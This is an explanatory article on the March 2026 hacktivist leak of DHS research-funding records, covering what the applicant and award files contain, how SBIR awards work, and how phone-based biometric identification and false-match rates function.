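# The March 2026 Leak of Homeland Security AI Surveillance Projects

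## What was leaked, and what the records can show

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is responsible for borders, immigration enforcement, transport security, disaster response and part of the country's cyber-defense. Congress created it in 2002, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, largely by moving existing agencies into it. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people from inside the country. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol, works at the borders and ports of entry. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens airline passengers.

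In March 2026, hacked records from one of the department's research offices appeared online. They list thousands of organizations that had asked DHS for research money, and the awards some of them won. Most of the later attention went to a handful of awards for AI software to watch airport camera feeds, phone equipment for scanning fingerprints, irises and faces, and a system to predict incidents from 911 calls.

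The records came from the Office of Industry Partnerships (OIP), a unit of the department's Science and Technology Directorate. The office takes research proposals from companies and manages the programs that fund them. One is Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), the federal program that pays small companies to test and prototype technology an agency has asked for, in phases that start with a feasibility study. DHS first publishes a solicitation topic describing a problem it wants solved, and companies respond with proposals. Another, the Silicon Valley Innovation Program, works with startups from around the world and offers them up to $2 million, according to the Security Industry Association's *How to Work With DHS S&T* (2024). The office also runs broad agency announcements, which are open calls for research on a wide subject.

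A DHS purchasing forecast, reproduced in HigherGov's *Industry Partnerships Portal*, describes a single web portal that handles everything from the first solicitation to the award and the delivery of results. That probably explains how one leak could contain both applicants and award winners.

### The release in March

The Department of Peace, as the hackers call themselves, gave a political reason for the release. Federal agents had killed two US citizens, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis, and the deaths had set off protests there. The group's statement, quoted at length in Cyber Daily's *Hacktivists claim breach of DHS, ICE data allegedly leaked* (2026), puns on both names, accuses DHS of "killing us" and says "people deserve to know which companies support them and what they're working on." The statement uses "I" throughout, so the "group" may be one person. TechRadar's *‘I can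 think of a couple Pretti Good reasons!’* includes a further message that taunts the department over its own security and accuses the contractors of waging war for money.

Distributed Denial of Secrets, a US nonprofit that archives and publishes hacked and leaked documents, put the files online on Sunday, March 1, under the title "ICE Contracts". The security researcher Micah Lee downloaded them the same day and built a website where anyone can browse the companies and filter them by state. In *Why hack the DHS?*, Lee (2026) called companies that contract with ICE morally bankrupt and hoped the data would help local campaigns against them. Technology outlets covered the leak over the next two days, mostly as a story about ICE and its suppliers.

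Reporting by the Guardian drew attention to the AI projects later in the month. *Leaked records and smart glasses expose DHS surveillance drift*, Biometric Update's summary of that reporting, identifies three kinds of project, each with its own terminology.

- **Phone scanning.** Some projects would let agents collect biometrics with smartphones and attached hardware. A biometric is a bodily measurement that helps a system recognize a person, such as a fingerprint, an iris or a face. In verification, the system checks a person against one claimed identity. In identification, it searches a whole database for a match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly accepts as the same person.
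- **Airport cameras.** Other projects would analyze footage from around TSA checkpoints, follow people through it, catalog how they look and raise automatic alerts. The general name for software that detects, tracks and describes people or objects in camera footage is video analytics.
- **911 calls.** One platform would take in call data from around the country, draw heat maps and predict trends in incidents. In the United States these calls go to public safety answering points (PSAPs), the centers that answer them and send responders. Such a platform comes close to predictive policing, the use of past data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved, in order to direct police.

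By March 3, DHS had neither confirmed nor denied the breach, according to TechRepublic's *Hacktivists Claim DHS Breach, Leak 6,600+ ICE Contractor Records* (2026), and neither DHS nor ICE immediately replied to TechRadar's request for comment. TechRepublic also raised the possibility that some of the material was compiled from sources already online rather than obtained in a breach. This is plausible for the list of awards, since the government publishes much of the same information. It is less plausible for the list of applicants, which includes tax numbers and internal comments by DHS staff.

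### The October leak and the same name

The Department of Peace resurfaced on October 28, 2026, when Distributed Denial of Secrets published a far more dangerous set of records and credited the group as the source. The records cover more than 41,000 DHS employees and contractors, including people in sensitive fields such as surveillance and human intelligence (Reuters, *Leak website releases data on thousands of US Homeland Security employees*, 2026). The group claimed responsibility and cited its opposition to immigration enforcement, Nextgov reported in *DHS personnel leak exposes contact details and sensitive job information* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The next day, Nextgov's *DHS leak exposes contact information on intelligence personnel* (DiMolfetta, 2026) warned that foreign intelligence services or criminals could use the details to find intelligence officials and send them messages that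 look legitimate.

The leak of intelligence contacts traces back to the Department of Peace, or at least to somebody using that name. Unicorn Riot's *‘Icepick’ Leak Exposes Thousands of Homeland Security Personnel, Groups and More* explicitly links it to the March leak and quotes the earlier statement about Minneapolis. The two releases share a name, a publisher and a cause, which is decent evidence of a common source but cannot prove that the same people were behind both.

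The second time, the group cited a different trigger, a July 17 remark by the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, about "turning up the heat". The records run to August 19, 2026, according to *DHS leak* (Constantin, 2026), so they cannot all be left over from the March leak.

This time DHS responded, telling reporters that it was "aware of a potential breach". By the following day it had filed a takedown notice. The Washington Post's *Hackers identify thousands of DHS employees in massive data breach* (2026) reports that the newspaper confirmed the database's authenticity with current and former DHS officials. Starks (2026), in *Leak site publishes data on more than 41,000 DHS employees*, found many current staff of the department's cybersecurity agency in the database, along with some former leaders who had left years before.

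Estimates of the size of the exposure differ. NPR's *Hackers expose the identities of more than 40,000 DHS employees* (2026) puts it at about a fifth of a workforce of just over 220,000, while a WIRED analysis cited by Constantin puts it at about a seventh. Contractors in the data may account for some of the difference.

All this makes the group more believable in general, but it does not verify the March files, which hold a different kind of record. The October data covers staff, their offices and the internal systems they can access, while the March data covers companies and research awards.

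### Two files

The March release is a 17.04-megabyte download, about the size of a few phone photos, according to the Distributed Denial of Secrets listing reproduced in beSpacific's *Tracking ICE contracts with over 6,000 different entities* (2026). Lee found two files inside, one of contractors (13.4 megabytes) and one of contracts (3.6 megabytes). Both are in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data that is easier for software to read than for people.

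The larger file is misnamed, because it covers everyone who applied. It lists company names and websites, along with employees' names, phone numbers, email addresses and sometimes job titles. It also includes street addresses, some of which may be home addresses, and tax numbers. The tax numbers may include Social Security numbers, presumably because the owner of a one-person business can use one in place of a company number. The file also contains the codes the federal government uses to identify its contractors, and notes by DHS staff about updates to the entries.

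The smaller file covers awards. In a searchable version of the data, the columns include each award's identification number, program, phase and type, and two sums of money, the "total award" and the "total obligation", according to peq42's summary in *DHS Contracts Database Interface*. In federal budgeting, an obligation is money the government has legally committed to pay. An award's value can be higher because it may include later stages that the agency never orders.

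That difference affects the best-known number from the leak. Biometric Update reports more than 1,400 funded contracts worth a total of $845 million, but doesn't say which of the two sums it added up. If the total is the value of the awards, DHS may have spent much less. Either way, the typical award is modest for a government contract. The average is about $600,000, and one very large award raises it.

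The total also covers more than one year. DHS has had an SBIR program since 2004, and the trade site Intelligence Community News has reported that the department passed its 1,000th SBIR contract. Some 1,400 awards is about what one would expect from a long-running record, and perhaps a little low, since the office also runs other programs. The hackers warned that both lists were "likely incomplete".

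Accounts differ on the number of applicants. The group counted 6,681 organizations, which Distributed Denial of Secrets rounded to "over 6,000". Biometric Update reported that more than 6,800 companies had bid on projects. Neither the group nor Biometric Update gives a method for its figure. The most likely explanation is that the entries were merged differently, since a company can appear under two spellings or register twice, and some winners may be in the awards file but not in the other. The two figures differ by about 2 percent, which doesn't affect the dispute over the leak.

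### Applicants are not contractors, and the office is not ICE

A much bigger error crept into the coverage. TechRepublic's headline called the entries "ICE Contractor Records", and TechRadar's had over 6,000 companies "working with the DHS". But the 6,681 organizations are those that applied. Suppose that each of the 1,400 or so awards had gone to a different organization. Even then, only about one applicant in five would have won anything. The true share is probably lower, because a company that completes a feasibility study can win a second award to build the prototype. (A fuller list of awards would push it back up somewhat.)

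Distributed Denial of Secrets advertised the data by naming Anduril, Microsoft, Oracle, Palantir and Raytheon, among others. A company's presence in the larger file shows only that it applied to this office. An award would appear in the smaller file, but that file doesn't cover what the company sells to DHS through other channels. The group conceded that the list was mixed. It said it had no objection to NASA, the universities or the water safety organizations, and noted that the list also included the FBI and DHS itself.

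"ICE contracts" is also a loose label for the work the awards funded, because the office funds research for the whole department. DHS says its SBIR topics serve agencies including CBP and the Coast Guard, as well as emergency managers, and range from explosives detection and aviation screening to chemical and biological defense. Some of this work could end up with ICE. A phone that reads fingerprints, for example, would be useful to immigration officers whichever agency asked for it first. But each project needs its own evidence of a link to ICE.

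There are better sources than the leaked file for finding out who works for ICE. Six weeks before the leak, *The Companies Behind ICE* (Shaw and Moore, 2026) mapped the agency's contractors from public spending data and found more than 600 companies, less than a tenth of the number in the headlines. The contracts in the leaked file total $845 million, accumulated over many years. That is under 3 percent of the $30.1 billion in contract obligations that DHS made in the first half of fiscal year 2026 alone, according to Bloomberg Government's *Q1, Q2 DHS Spending Spike Boosts Agency Contracts* (2026).

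The largest award in the file, which Lee noticed first, illustrates the problem. It was $70 million to Cyber Apex Solutions for a program to protect banks from hackers, and it ran from March 31, 2017 to March 31, 2022. In a post about ICE contracts, though, it looks like spending on immigration enforcement.

DHS itself had announced the award in July 2017. According to the announcement, as relayed in Intelligence Community News' *DHS taps Cyber Apex Solutions for applied cybersecurity research*, the company would gather a consortium of researchers, companies and academics and look among them for tools that could fill gaps in the defenses of critical infrastructure, beginning with the financial sector. A panel of security chiefs from banks, the Treasury and DHS would define the gaps. The areas of interest included malware detection and insider threats. DHS used an "other transaction agreement",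 a flexible kind of deal exempt from most of the usual federal purchasing rules.

DHS gave the $70 million as a maximum value. *DHS picks Cyber Apex Solutions for critical infrastructure cyber research agreement* (Wilkers, 2017) also described a "potential" five-year, $70 million award, which would reach other companies through individual project agreements. If the $845 million total counts this award in full, a single cyber-defense program makes up about 8 percent of it.

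The underlying program began in 2016, under President Obama. The agreement started in Donald Trump's first term and ended under President Biden, almost three years before the present administration took office. Reading the whole file as a record of Trump's second-term immigration policy would therefore misrepresent this award and every other one that had ended by January 2025.

### What was new, and how to check it

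Much of the awards file was already public, though scattered across different sources. DHS has announced SBIR winners before, and in June 2022 Intelligence Community News carried its notice of a round worth about $4.5 million. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had compiled a dataset of technology companies in the homeland security market and last updated it in January 2026, two months before the hack. The Department of Peace claimed only that its second list did not appear in the public part of the office's own website "as far as I could tell". That could be true even if most of the awards are listed in federal spending databases.

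Governments routinely publish who won a contract but much less often who applied and lost, so the names of several thousand unsuccessful bidders in the applicant list were probably new to the public, as were the internal remarks and many of the personal details. The personal details add nothing to public understanding of surveillance, and they expose people whose employers may never have received money from DHS. The only new thing about the awards file was that it made the office's projects easier to search, by putting them in one place where a reporter could look for words like "biometric" or "camera".

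An outsider can check an award without touching the personal data by looking up the company's name or the award number in the government's own records and seeing whether the company, dates and amount match. EFF publishes a step-by-step guide to searching these records for DHS agencies. One of the main databases in the guide, the Federal Procurement Data System, shut down in February 2026, and its contract data moved to SAM.gov. Awards are also still searchable on USAspending.gov. SBIR awards usually have a public summary of the proposed work, and the original solicitation topic shows what DHS had asked for.

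Cyber Apex passes this test because the company, the five-year term and the $70 million all match what DHS announced in 2017. The file's start date is about four months before the announcement, but agencies often publicize deals after signing them. The match is good evidence that the entry is accurate, but weaker evidence that the file came from inside DHS, because a forger could have copied the same facts from the press. The test does not work for failed applications, which leave little or no public trace.

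A confirmed award shows that DHS agreed to pay a company for research. The attached summary describes what the company proposed to do, usually in optimistic terms because the company was seeking funding. Other documents are needed to establish whether the prototype worked and whether any agency used it. One is the AI use case inventory, the public list of AI systems that each federal agency must publish. Some systems are also labeled "high-impact AI", which means that their output is a main basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. The label triggers extra safeguards.

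Biometric Update compared the leaked projects with the DHS inventory and found them similar to systems that CBP and TSA already list for facial matching, image analysis and checkpoint video, some in operation and some not yet deployed. It concluded that the research looks like an extension of existing surveillance, but acknowledged that not every project will become an operational system. This is a fair reading of the department's interests, but it does not establish that any particular prototype in the leak became a particular system in the inventory. Establishing that would take a later contract for the same product or a DHS document that names it.

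## How a research topic becomes a DHS contract

Congress created SBIR in 1982 to reserve a share of federal research money for small companies. Its rules are in section 638 of title 15 of the US Code. The program has no separate budget line, so its money comes from agencies' research budgets. Each agency that spends more than $100 million a year on outside research must set aside at least 3.2 percent of that money for SBIR, according to *Small Business Research Programs* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. Outside research is work done by anyone not on the agency's staff, including companies, universities and states.

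Eleven agencies run SBIR programs, and the one at DHS is small. The official overview, *Participating Federal Agencies*, puts its budget at $18 million, compared with $2.3 billion for the Pentagon's. At $18 million a year, DHS would have spent about $400 million through SBIR since 2004, less than half of the $845 million in the leaked awards file. Much of the leaked total therefore probably came through the research office's other programs.

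SBIR applicants must generally have fewer than 500 employees, and US citizens or permanent residents must own and control the company. Microsoft and Raytheon, two of the companies whose names drew attention to the leak, are far too big to qualify. If they applied to the office, it was presumably for something else.

### From a need to a proposal

Research topics start inside DHS, where the Science and Technology Directorate collects them once a year to meet the needs of the department's operating agencies, according to a copy of the DHS program page on the grant-listing site Granted AI. DHS described the next steps in unusual detail in its November 2020 draft call for proposals for the 2021 round, numbered 21.1. The dollar amounts have risen since then, but the sequence seems largely unchanged.

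DHS releases the topics in draft about a month before it accepts proposals. During that month, a company can email the official in charge of a topic to ask what the requirement means, but can't ask for advice on how to meet it. Once the formal solicitation opens, companies can no longer contact that official privately.

A Phase I proposal has a technical section of up to 20 pages, a budget, a one-page chart and a cover sheet with a short abstract. The company must explain what it would build, who would do the work, and how the product would eventually reach a particular DHS agency, another part of the government or private buyers. The company must do at least two-thirds of the Phase I work itself, which stops a small firm from winning the money and passing the job to a large one.

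Evaluators then score the proposal on technical merit, staff qualifications and sales potential, in that order of importance. They rate each from "excellent" to "unacceptable". A "good" proposal has only "a reasonable likelihood of satisfying the topic objectives". They consider price last and decide only whether it is acceptable. In Phase II, sales potential counts more than staff qualifications.

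None of these criteria concerns privacy or civil liberties. If a topic's requirements include such protections, they count toward technical merit. Otherwise, the scoring gives a company no particular reason to add them. The procurement site Sweetspot lists the same three main criteria in its summary of the 2025 solicitation.

### What each phase buys

The phases differ in what DHS pays for and what it receives. The higher sums in the table come from a newer copy of the DHS program page, also on Granted AI.

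| | Purpose | Usual sum and length | What the company delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Find out whether the idea is feasible | $150,000 in 2021, later up to $175,000, for five months | Monthly reports, a presentation of the results and a final report |
| Phase II | Build a prototype | $1 million for 24 months in 2021, later $1–1.5 million for 24–36 months | Quarterly reports, a prototype and a final report |
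| Phase III | Sell the product or put it to use | No limit, but no SBIR money | Whatever the new contract requires |

In Phase I, DHS pays the company a fixed price. In Phase II, it covers the company's costs and adds a set fee, so the government carries more of the risk that the work will be harder than expected. The company normally keeps the patent rights to its inventions, and the government gets a free license to use them.

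Even a finished Phase II prototype can be far from use in an airport or a patrol car. HSToday's *DHS Awards $1M to S. Dakota Small Business for Enhanced Detection* describes a typical case. After a feasibility study, Synthetik Applied Technologies won $999,406 to spend 24 months on a scanner to detect traces of explosives and drugs on luggage and laptops. The DHS official in charge of the topic hoped for "a workable prototype" that agencies could test in their laboratories.

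Projects can become large in Phase III, which covers any work that "derives from, extends, or completes" an earlier SBIR project, as long as the money comes from outside the SBIR program. The buyer does not have to hold another competition, because under the program's rules the competition for the original award is sufficient. A company that beat a few others for a five-month study can therefore receive a contract many times larger without competing again. Phase I winners qualify even if they never built a Phase II prototype.

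A Phase III contract is what to look for when tracing a leaked project into use. DHS awards these contracts, and Intelligence Community News reported one to a company called CryptoMove in August 2020. But a Phase III contract can pay for further development, so it shows that someone wanted the technology enough to spend other money on it, not necessarily that anyone used it.

### Solicitation 25.1

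The 2025 round, numbered 25.1, matters most here because its topics include 911 data and biometric collection by phone. DHS previewed the topics in late 2024 in a draft notice that OrangeSlices AI carried, and the officials in charge of the topics discussed them at a symposium that November. DHS issued the formal solicitation on December 19, according to HigherGov's *U.S. Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Program* (2024). It posted answers to companies' questions on January 10 and 14, 2025, and closed the round at 1 p.m. on January 21.

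Public Spend Forum, a site about government purchasing, lists the five topics with their official titles and codes:

- DHS251-001, "Fentanyl Attribution Forensics/Source Profiling", for tracing seized drugs back to a common source.
- DHS251-002, "Enabling Data Analysis, Situational Awareness, and Cybersecurity for NG911 Public Safety Answering Points", for the centers that take 911 calls. NG911 is the newer, internet-based version of the 911 system.
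- DHS251-003, "On-Person Screening Stream of Commerce Analysis Tool", for security screening. "Stream of commerce" is screeners' jargon for the ordinary run of people and belongings that pass through a checkpoint.
- DHS251-004, "Securing Video Communications to Prevent Digital Injection Attacks", for stopping an impostor from feeding fake video into a call in place of a live camera picture.
- DHS251-005, "Wired Interconnection Cable/Adapter from Mobile Device to Biometric Collection", for connecting a phone to a device that collects biometrics.

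None of the titles mentions AI, though the full topic descriptions may. DHS included AI in the title of a 2022 topic on automated distress alerts. But a company can also use AI to address a problem that DHS described without mentioning it, so searching topic titles for "AI" would miss much of the relevant work.

The projects span two administrations. DHS staff wrote the topics under President Biden, quite possibly before anyone knew who would win the November election. Donald Trump took office at noon on January 20, 2025, and companies had until about 25 hours later to submit proposals. The awards came in May, under Trump. The topics, including those behind the 911 and biometric projects, predate his administration's deportation campaign and are poor evidence of what it wanted.

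Even so, the awards can't be attributed to Biden, because under the 2021 rules DHS need not award a contract even to a proposal it has selected, and it can end a running contract if it judges that doing so is in the government's interest. Trump's officials could have dropped a topic, but in at least the fentanyl case they signed the contract. A later administration can also use a tool for something other than its original purpose. The fairest reading is that the department's research arm wanted these tools both before and after the change of president.

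### How to read an award record

The government's SBIR website has a public page for each award. One example is *Chemical and Physical Profiling to Attribute Illicit Substance Origins* (2025), from the fentanyl topic. Physical Sciences Inc., of Andover, Massachusetts, won the Phase I award, and the work ran from May 13 to October 12, 2025. The award was $174,955, which is $45 below the ceiling. Companies know the ceiling and price their proposals to fit, so the amount is little evidence of how much DHS cared about the project.

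The topic code, DHS251-001, identifies the agency, the year and round, and the topic. It is the most useful item on the page because readers can use it to find the department's own statement of what it needed. The contract number, 70RSAT25C00000010, consists of a code for the buying office, the fiscal year, the letter C for contract and a serial number. The solicitation's number begins the same way but has an R, for request for proposals, in place of the C. Readers can use the contract number to look up payments and contract changes in the federal spending databases.

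The abstract comes next, and it is the part that tends to appear in news stories. Physical Sciences "proposes to develop" a package that would examine seized drugs in two ways. A standard laboratory instrument would separate each sample into its chemical components and identify them, with new algorithms to pick out substances that overlap or are present only in traces. Image-recognition software would look for small differences in pills' color, shape and imprint. A language model that can handle several kinds of data would describe the features found, and further software would classify the substance and group samples that seem to share a source. A database of the links between samples would help investigators find patterns in how the drugs are made and distributed.

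The company wrote the abstract to win the contract, although it reads like a description of a working system. Under the 2021 rules, the abstract is part of the proposal's cover sheet. It can be no longer than 250 words and must mention results and possible commercial uses, even though the contract hasn't started. If the proposal wins, DHS posts the abstract online. This one would have been due by January 21, almost four months before the work began.

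For the feasibility study, the company planned to demonstrate its algorithms on "proxy samples", presumably stand-ins for real seized drugs. Its target, which it expected to meet, was an 85 percent chance of recognizing a pill the software had seen before. That figure means little without a false match rate, which is not given, because software that declared every pair of pills a match would recognize 100 percent of them.

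It is much harder to find out whether Physical Sciences hit its target. The cover sheet has two longer sections, on the project's aims and its anticipated results, but DHS keeps both for government use. The final report goes to DHS, and the program's rules protect the technical data in it for a period of years. The public can therefore read what a company promised, but usually not how the project turned out. The same is true of a camera system or a 911 platform, whose abstract may describe predicting or tracking as though the software already did it.

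### How many projects get further

Every Phase I winner may apply for Phase II. In the 2022 round, 30 companies won Phase I contracts in 11 technology areas, according to GovConWire's *DHS Awards 30 Small Biz Research Contracts*. In August 2023, ExecutiveGov reported 15 Phase II awards from that round, so half of the companies advanced to Phase II.

The previous round had a lower rate. Intelligence Community News reported in *DHS awards 29 small businesses R&D contracts* that DHS had awarded 29 Phase I contracts. In June 2022, DHS announced $9.8 million for prototypes, or about ten awards at up to $1 million each, roughly a third of the original 29. This estimate assumes that the June announcement covered the whole round and nothing else, which fits the timing but isn't certain.

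Two rounds are not many, but they give a reasonable range of a third to a half. (The program also has an official benchmark of one Phase II award for every four Phase I awards. It applies only to companies that have won more than 20 Phase I awards in five years, so it is a minimum for frequent winners and not an estimate of anyone's chances.)

Limited funding probably explains much of the drop. In July 2023 DHS announced $3.15 million for 20 feasibility studies, and the following month it announced $14.9 million for the 15 prototypes. The total, just over $18 million, is almost exactly the program's stated annual budget. DHS can afford about 15 prototypes a year at $1 million each, and fewer at the newer, higher sums. Some companies that fail to reach Phase II may therefore have had good ideas.

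But the rate at which companies reach the prototype stage understates how often DHS gets a prototype for a topic. The 15 awards of 2023 covered ten topics, according to Defense Daily's *DHS S&T Awards Prototype Contracts To 15 Small Companies*, and the round had begun with 11. DHS typically pays two or three companies to study the same problem, then continues with one or two of them. One company's 911 software might have an even chance of reaching the prototype stage, but the chance that some company builds a prototype for the 911 topic is much higher, at least in a normal year.

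There does not seem to be a published figure for how often Phase II projects lead to operational use. DHS collects some of the information when a company with an earlier Phase II award applies for another. The company must report its sales, its outside investment and whether any DHS system in the field uses the technology. A company that doesn't apply again has less reason to report this, because yearly updates are voluntary after its final entry in the government's database. DHS also publishes success stories, but those alone don't give a success rate. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members of Congress complain that certain companies live off repeated SBIR awards and sell little. The share of DHS feasibility studies that end in operational use is very likely well below the third to a half that reach Phase II, though nobody outside the department can say how far below.

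### The lapse of 2025–26

A lapse in the SBIR program then affected the companies in the 2025 round. Congress has to renew the program periodically, and its authority expired on September 30, 2025. The House had passed a one-year extension earlier that month, but the Senate blocked it. Existing contracts continued, but all 11 agencies stopped awarding new ones.

The Physical Sciences contract ended 12 days after the authority did, and any others that began in mid-May and ran the usual five months would have ended around then. On the 2021 schedule, companies would have submitted Phase II proposals around November and started work around March, but the lapse covered that entire period. DHS confirmed that it could not issue Phase I or Phase II solicitations or awards until Congress acted, as HSToday's *DHS Clarifies SBIR Phase III Process as Federal Innovation Program Remains in Limbo* (2026)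 reported.

When the files leaked on March 1, 2026, the feasibility studies from solicitation 25.1 had probably been over for more than four months, and the law barred DHS from paying for the next stage through SBIR. The companies had probably submitted their final reports and were waiting, although readers who learned of the projects that month could easily have thought the department was building them.

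DHS said that Phase III work could continue during the lapse because it doesn't use SBIR money. An agency such as CBP or TSA that liked the result of a feasibility study could therefore have paid for more work from its own budget, without a new competition. That would have been a big step to take based on a five-month study, but because it was possible, the lapse alone doesn't prove that every project stopped.

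The Senate passed a renewal on March 3, two days after the leak, and the House followed on March 17, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). Trump signed it on April 13, extending the program until September 30, 2031.

The new law is stricter about foreign ties. Agencies must check whether applicants pose a security risk and reject them in more cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). DHS may have been behind on this, because in 2024 government auditors found that it was one of three agencies without a documented process for asking counterintelligence staff for help with such checks. From fiscal year 2027, agencies must also limit how many proposals one company can submit.

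The law's most generous provision allows awards of up to $30 million to turn a Phase II prototype into an operational system, if the company finds matching money. Only agencies that spend more than $100 million a year on SBIR can offer these awards, and DHS spends less than a fifth of that, so a surveillance prototype at DHS will still need a buyer with a separate budget.

In November 2026, the government's public award database, *Portfolio*, showed no Phase II awards from solicitation 25.1. This is weak evidence that none had been made, because the database runs months behind. Its managers did not expect the records for fiscal year 2025 to be complete until March 2026, so awards from the summer or fall of 2026 could easily be missing. DHS is also slow at this stage even in ordinary times. In the 2021 and 2022 rounds, it announced the prototype awards about eight or nine months after the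 feasibility studies ended. If DHS took as long after the April renewal, the first Phase II awards would come around the turn of 2027.

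## Turning agents' phones into biometric scanners

Under topic DHS251-005 in the 2025 round, DHS asked companies for a small adapter cable that would connect an ordinary fingerprint or iris scanner to an agent's phone and carry data and power between the two. The adapter needs no AI, but it matters because the phone can then reach a federal database covering more than 250 million people.

### Why DHS wanted a wire

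DHS gave its reasons in the draft topic, which Biometric Update's *DHS seeks wired interconnection for mobile devices to secure biometric data* quotes at length. Some of the agencies that wanted mobile scanning use only iPhones. Many companies sell biometric scanners for Android phones, but few sell them for iPhones. The iPhone-compatible scanners that read fingerprints by touch send their data over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi and use a wire, if they have one, only for power. Some of the agencies ban Bluetooth accessories because of the security risk, so their agents couldn't use these scanners.

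An iPhone's camera can photograph a face or take what the industry calls a contactless fingerprint, a photo of fingertips held up to the camera. But in late 2024, DHS's Office of Biometric Identity Management (OBIM), which runs the department's main biometric database, required contact fingerprints, which are taken by pressing fingers against a sensor.

The adapter had to work with Android phones and iPhones, and fit both Lightning, the port on older iPhones, and USB-C, the port on newer ones. It had to carry at least 480 megabits of data per second and up to 12 watts of power. These are modest requirements, since 480 megabits per second is the top speed of USB 2.0, a standard from 2000. At that speed, an uncompressed scan of four fingers at the usual 500 pixels per inch, about 2.4 megabytes, would transfer in 0.04 seconds. The software is probably harder to build, because the phone has to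 recognize scanners from several manufacturers.

DHS also asked for safeguards for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, but a cable can do little to protect privacy because agencies decide whom to scan and how long to keep the results.

DHS described the intended users as officers who make traffic stops and may come across someone on a watch list. Without a scanner, they borrow one from another agency or drive the person to a field office, which may be far away. DHS planned to test the finished prototype with the Secret Service, CBP and other agencies, and suggested that police forces, intelligence agencies and foreign partners might want it too.

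### What the awards bought

Press summaries of the leak link two companies, Idea Mind and Intellisense Systems, to phone scanning. If both won feasibility contracts under DHS251-005, each would have received at most about $175,000.

For that money, DHS asked for modeling and simulation, plus a schematic showing that an agent could hold the phone, scanner and adapter as a single unit. Any project from this topic was therefore probably only a finished design study for a cable when the records leaked.

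Biometric Update reported that the leak also included projects to capture contactless fingerprints with phones. DHS251-005 described contactless prints as inadequate, so some of the leaked phone work very likely came from other topics or earlier years.

### From finger to answer

Suppose an officer with such an adapter stops a driver who has no identification. The driver presses four fingers onto the scanner, which captures an image of the ridges. Software then checks the quality of the image, since no later step can restore detail that the scanner failed to capture. If the fingers are smudged, too dry or only half on the glass, the officer has to try again.

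The phone saves the images in a standard file with details such as the date and the agency, then sends the file over the mobile network. DHS required the ANSI/NIST-ITL format, which US agencies use to exchange biometrics. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also publishes guidance on mobile identification, which covers capturing fingerprints and faces, handling the images on the device and transmitting them.

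At the other end, software reduces each image to a template, a compact description that a computer can compare quickly. A fingerprint template mostly records where ridges end or split, and in which direction they run. A face template is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the photograph. A phone could create the template and send only that, which would use less data. But one company's templates usually don't work with another company's software, and examiners can't check them by eye, so agencies generally exchange images.

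The database software compares the new template with the stored ones and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score exceeds a chosen threshold, the software returns that record as a candidate. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more people who are in the database, and no setting avoids both errors.

OBIM also employs human examiners to review uncertain results, faulty records and candidate lists that need an expert's judgment. Its examination center works around the clock, and one of its tools is more than 20 years old and handles only full sets of ten fingerprints, according to Biometric Update's *DHS looks to consolidate aging biometric examination tools*. DHS has developed two newer systems to address data speed, matching accuracy and conflicts between identities, ExecutiveGov reported.

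Finally, the officer's screen shows either a name and some biographical details or a message that there is no match. Even a correct match can mislead, because the driver may have gained a green card or citizenship since the record was created.

### IDENT and HART

The main database for these searches is the Automated Biometric Identification System (IDENT). It held biometric records on over 262 million people in 2024, according to a DHS request for information reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *DHS posts BIRD RFI*. That number equals about three-quarters of the US population, although many of the people in the database live abroad.

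Most people in IDENT are there because they applied for a visa, arrived at an airport or requested an immigration benefit. Others are there because immigration officers arrested them. US citizens can also be in it, for example if they joined a trusted traveler program to get through the border faster. GovConWire's *DHS Conducting Market Research on Biometric Identity Technologies Ahead of HART Transition* (2024) noted that OBIM serves state and local governments as well as federal agencies.

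DHS has been trying to replace IDENT since at least February 2017, when it was asking companies for quotations on a successor, the Homeland Advanced Recognition Technology system, or HART (DHS, 2017). HART would move the matching from the department's own hardware to the cloud, and OBIM plans to add more kinds of biometrics and more users. The move was still under way in September 2024. When Illinois and Chicago sued over face scanning in January 2026, they named IDENT as one of the databases that agents search.

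### Why a large database produces false matches

Verification involves one comparison. Identification can involve hundreds of millions, and each is another chance for error. The expected number of false matches in a search is the number of records multiplied by the false match rate:

expected false matches = records × false match rate

If the false match rate is one in a million, a search of 262 million records should produce 262 false matches. Apple gives about the same rate for a stranger unlocking an iPhone with Face ID, but the phone makes only one comparison. The table shows the expected number of false matches for three rates and several database sizes. The smallest database is a set of jail booking records that ICE pays to search. The 200 million images are the ones searched by Mobile Fortify, the face recognition app that immigration agents use. The rates are illustrations, not measurements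 of these systems.

| Records searched | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (verification) | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| 5 million (booking records) | 500 | 5 | 0.005 |
| 200 million (Mobile Fortify) | 20,000 | 200 | 0.2 |
| 262 million (IDENT) | 26,200 | 262 | 0.26 |

Even with a false match rate of one in a billion, a search of 200 million images has about an 18 percent chance of returning at least one wrong person, if the errors are independent. At that rate, about 18,000 of every 100,000 searches would return a false match. In practice the errors are not independent, because relatives resemble each other and the same person may appear in a database many times. Agencies can also narrow a search by age or sex, which cuts the number of comparisons. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to any one search, but it explains why a system that performs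 very well at a boarding gate can do much worse in the street.

Accuracy also depends on whether the person is in the database, and many people stopped at random in an American town will not be. If an agent scans someone who has never been enrolled, the correct result is "no match", and any name returned is wrong.

### Fingers, irises and faces

The false match rate depends heavily on the body part compared and the image quality. One advantage of contact fingerprints is that the finger lies flat at a fixed distance from the sensor, so the scale is known and the lighting is constant. Another is that most people have ten fingers, so a system can compare more than one. If two fingers each had a false match rate of one in 10,000, and the errors were independent, the chance of both matching the wrong person would be one in 100 million.

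Contactless prints lose some of the first advantage. The finger is curved, its distance from the camera varies, and shadows can hide ridges. The software must also compare the photo with older prints made by pressing a finger flat, which stretches the skin slightly. These problems gave OBIM a good reason to insist on contact.

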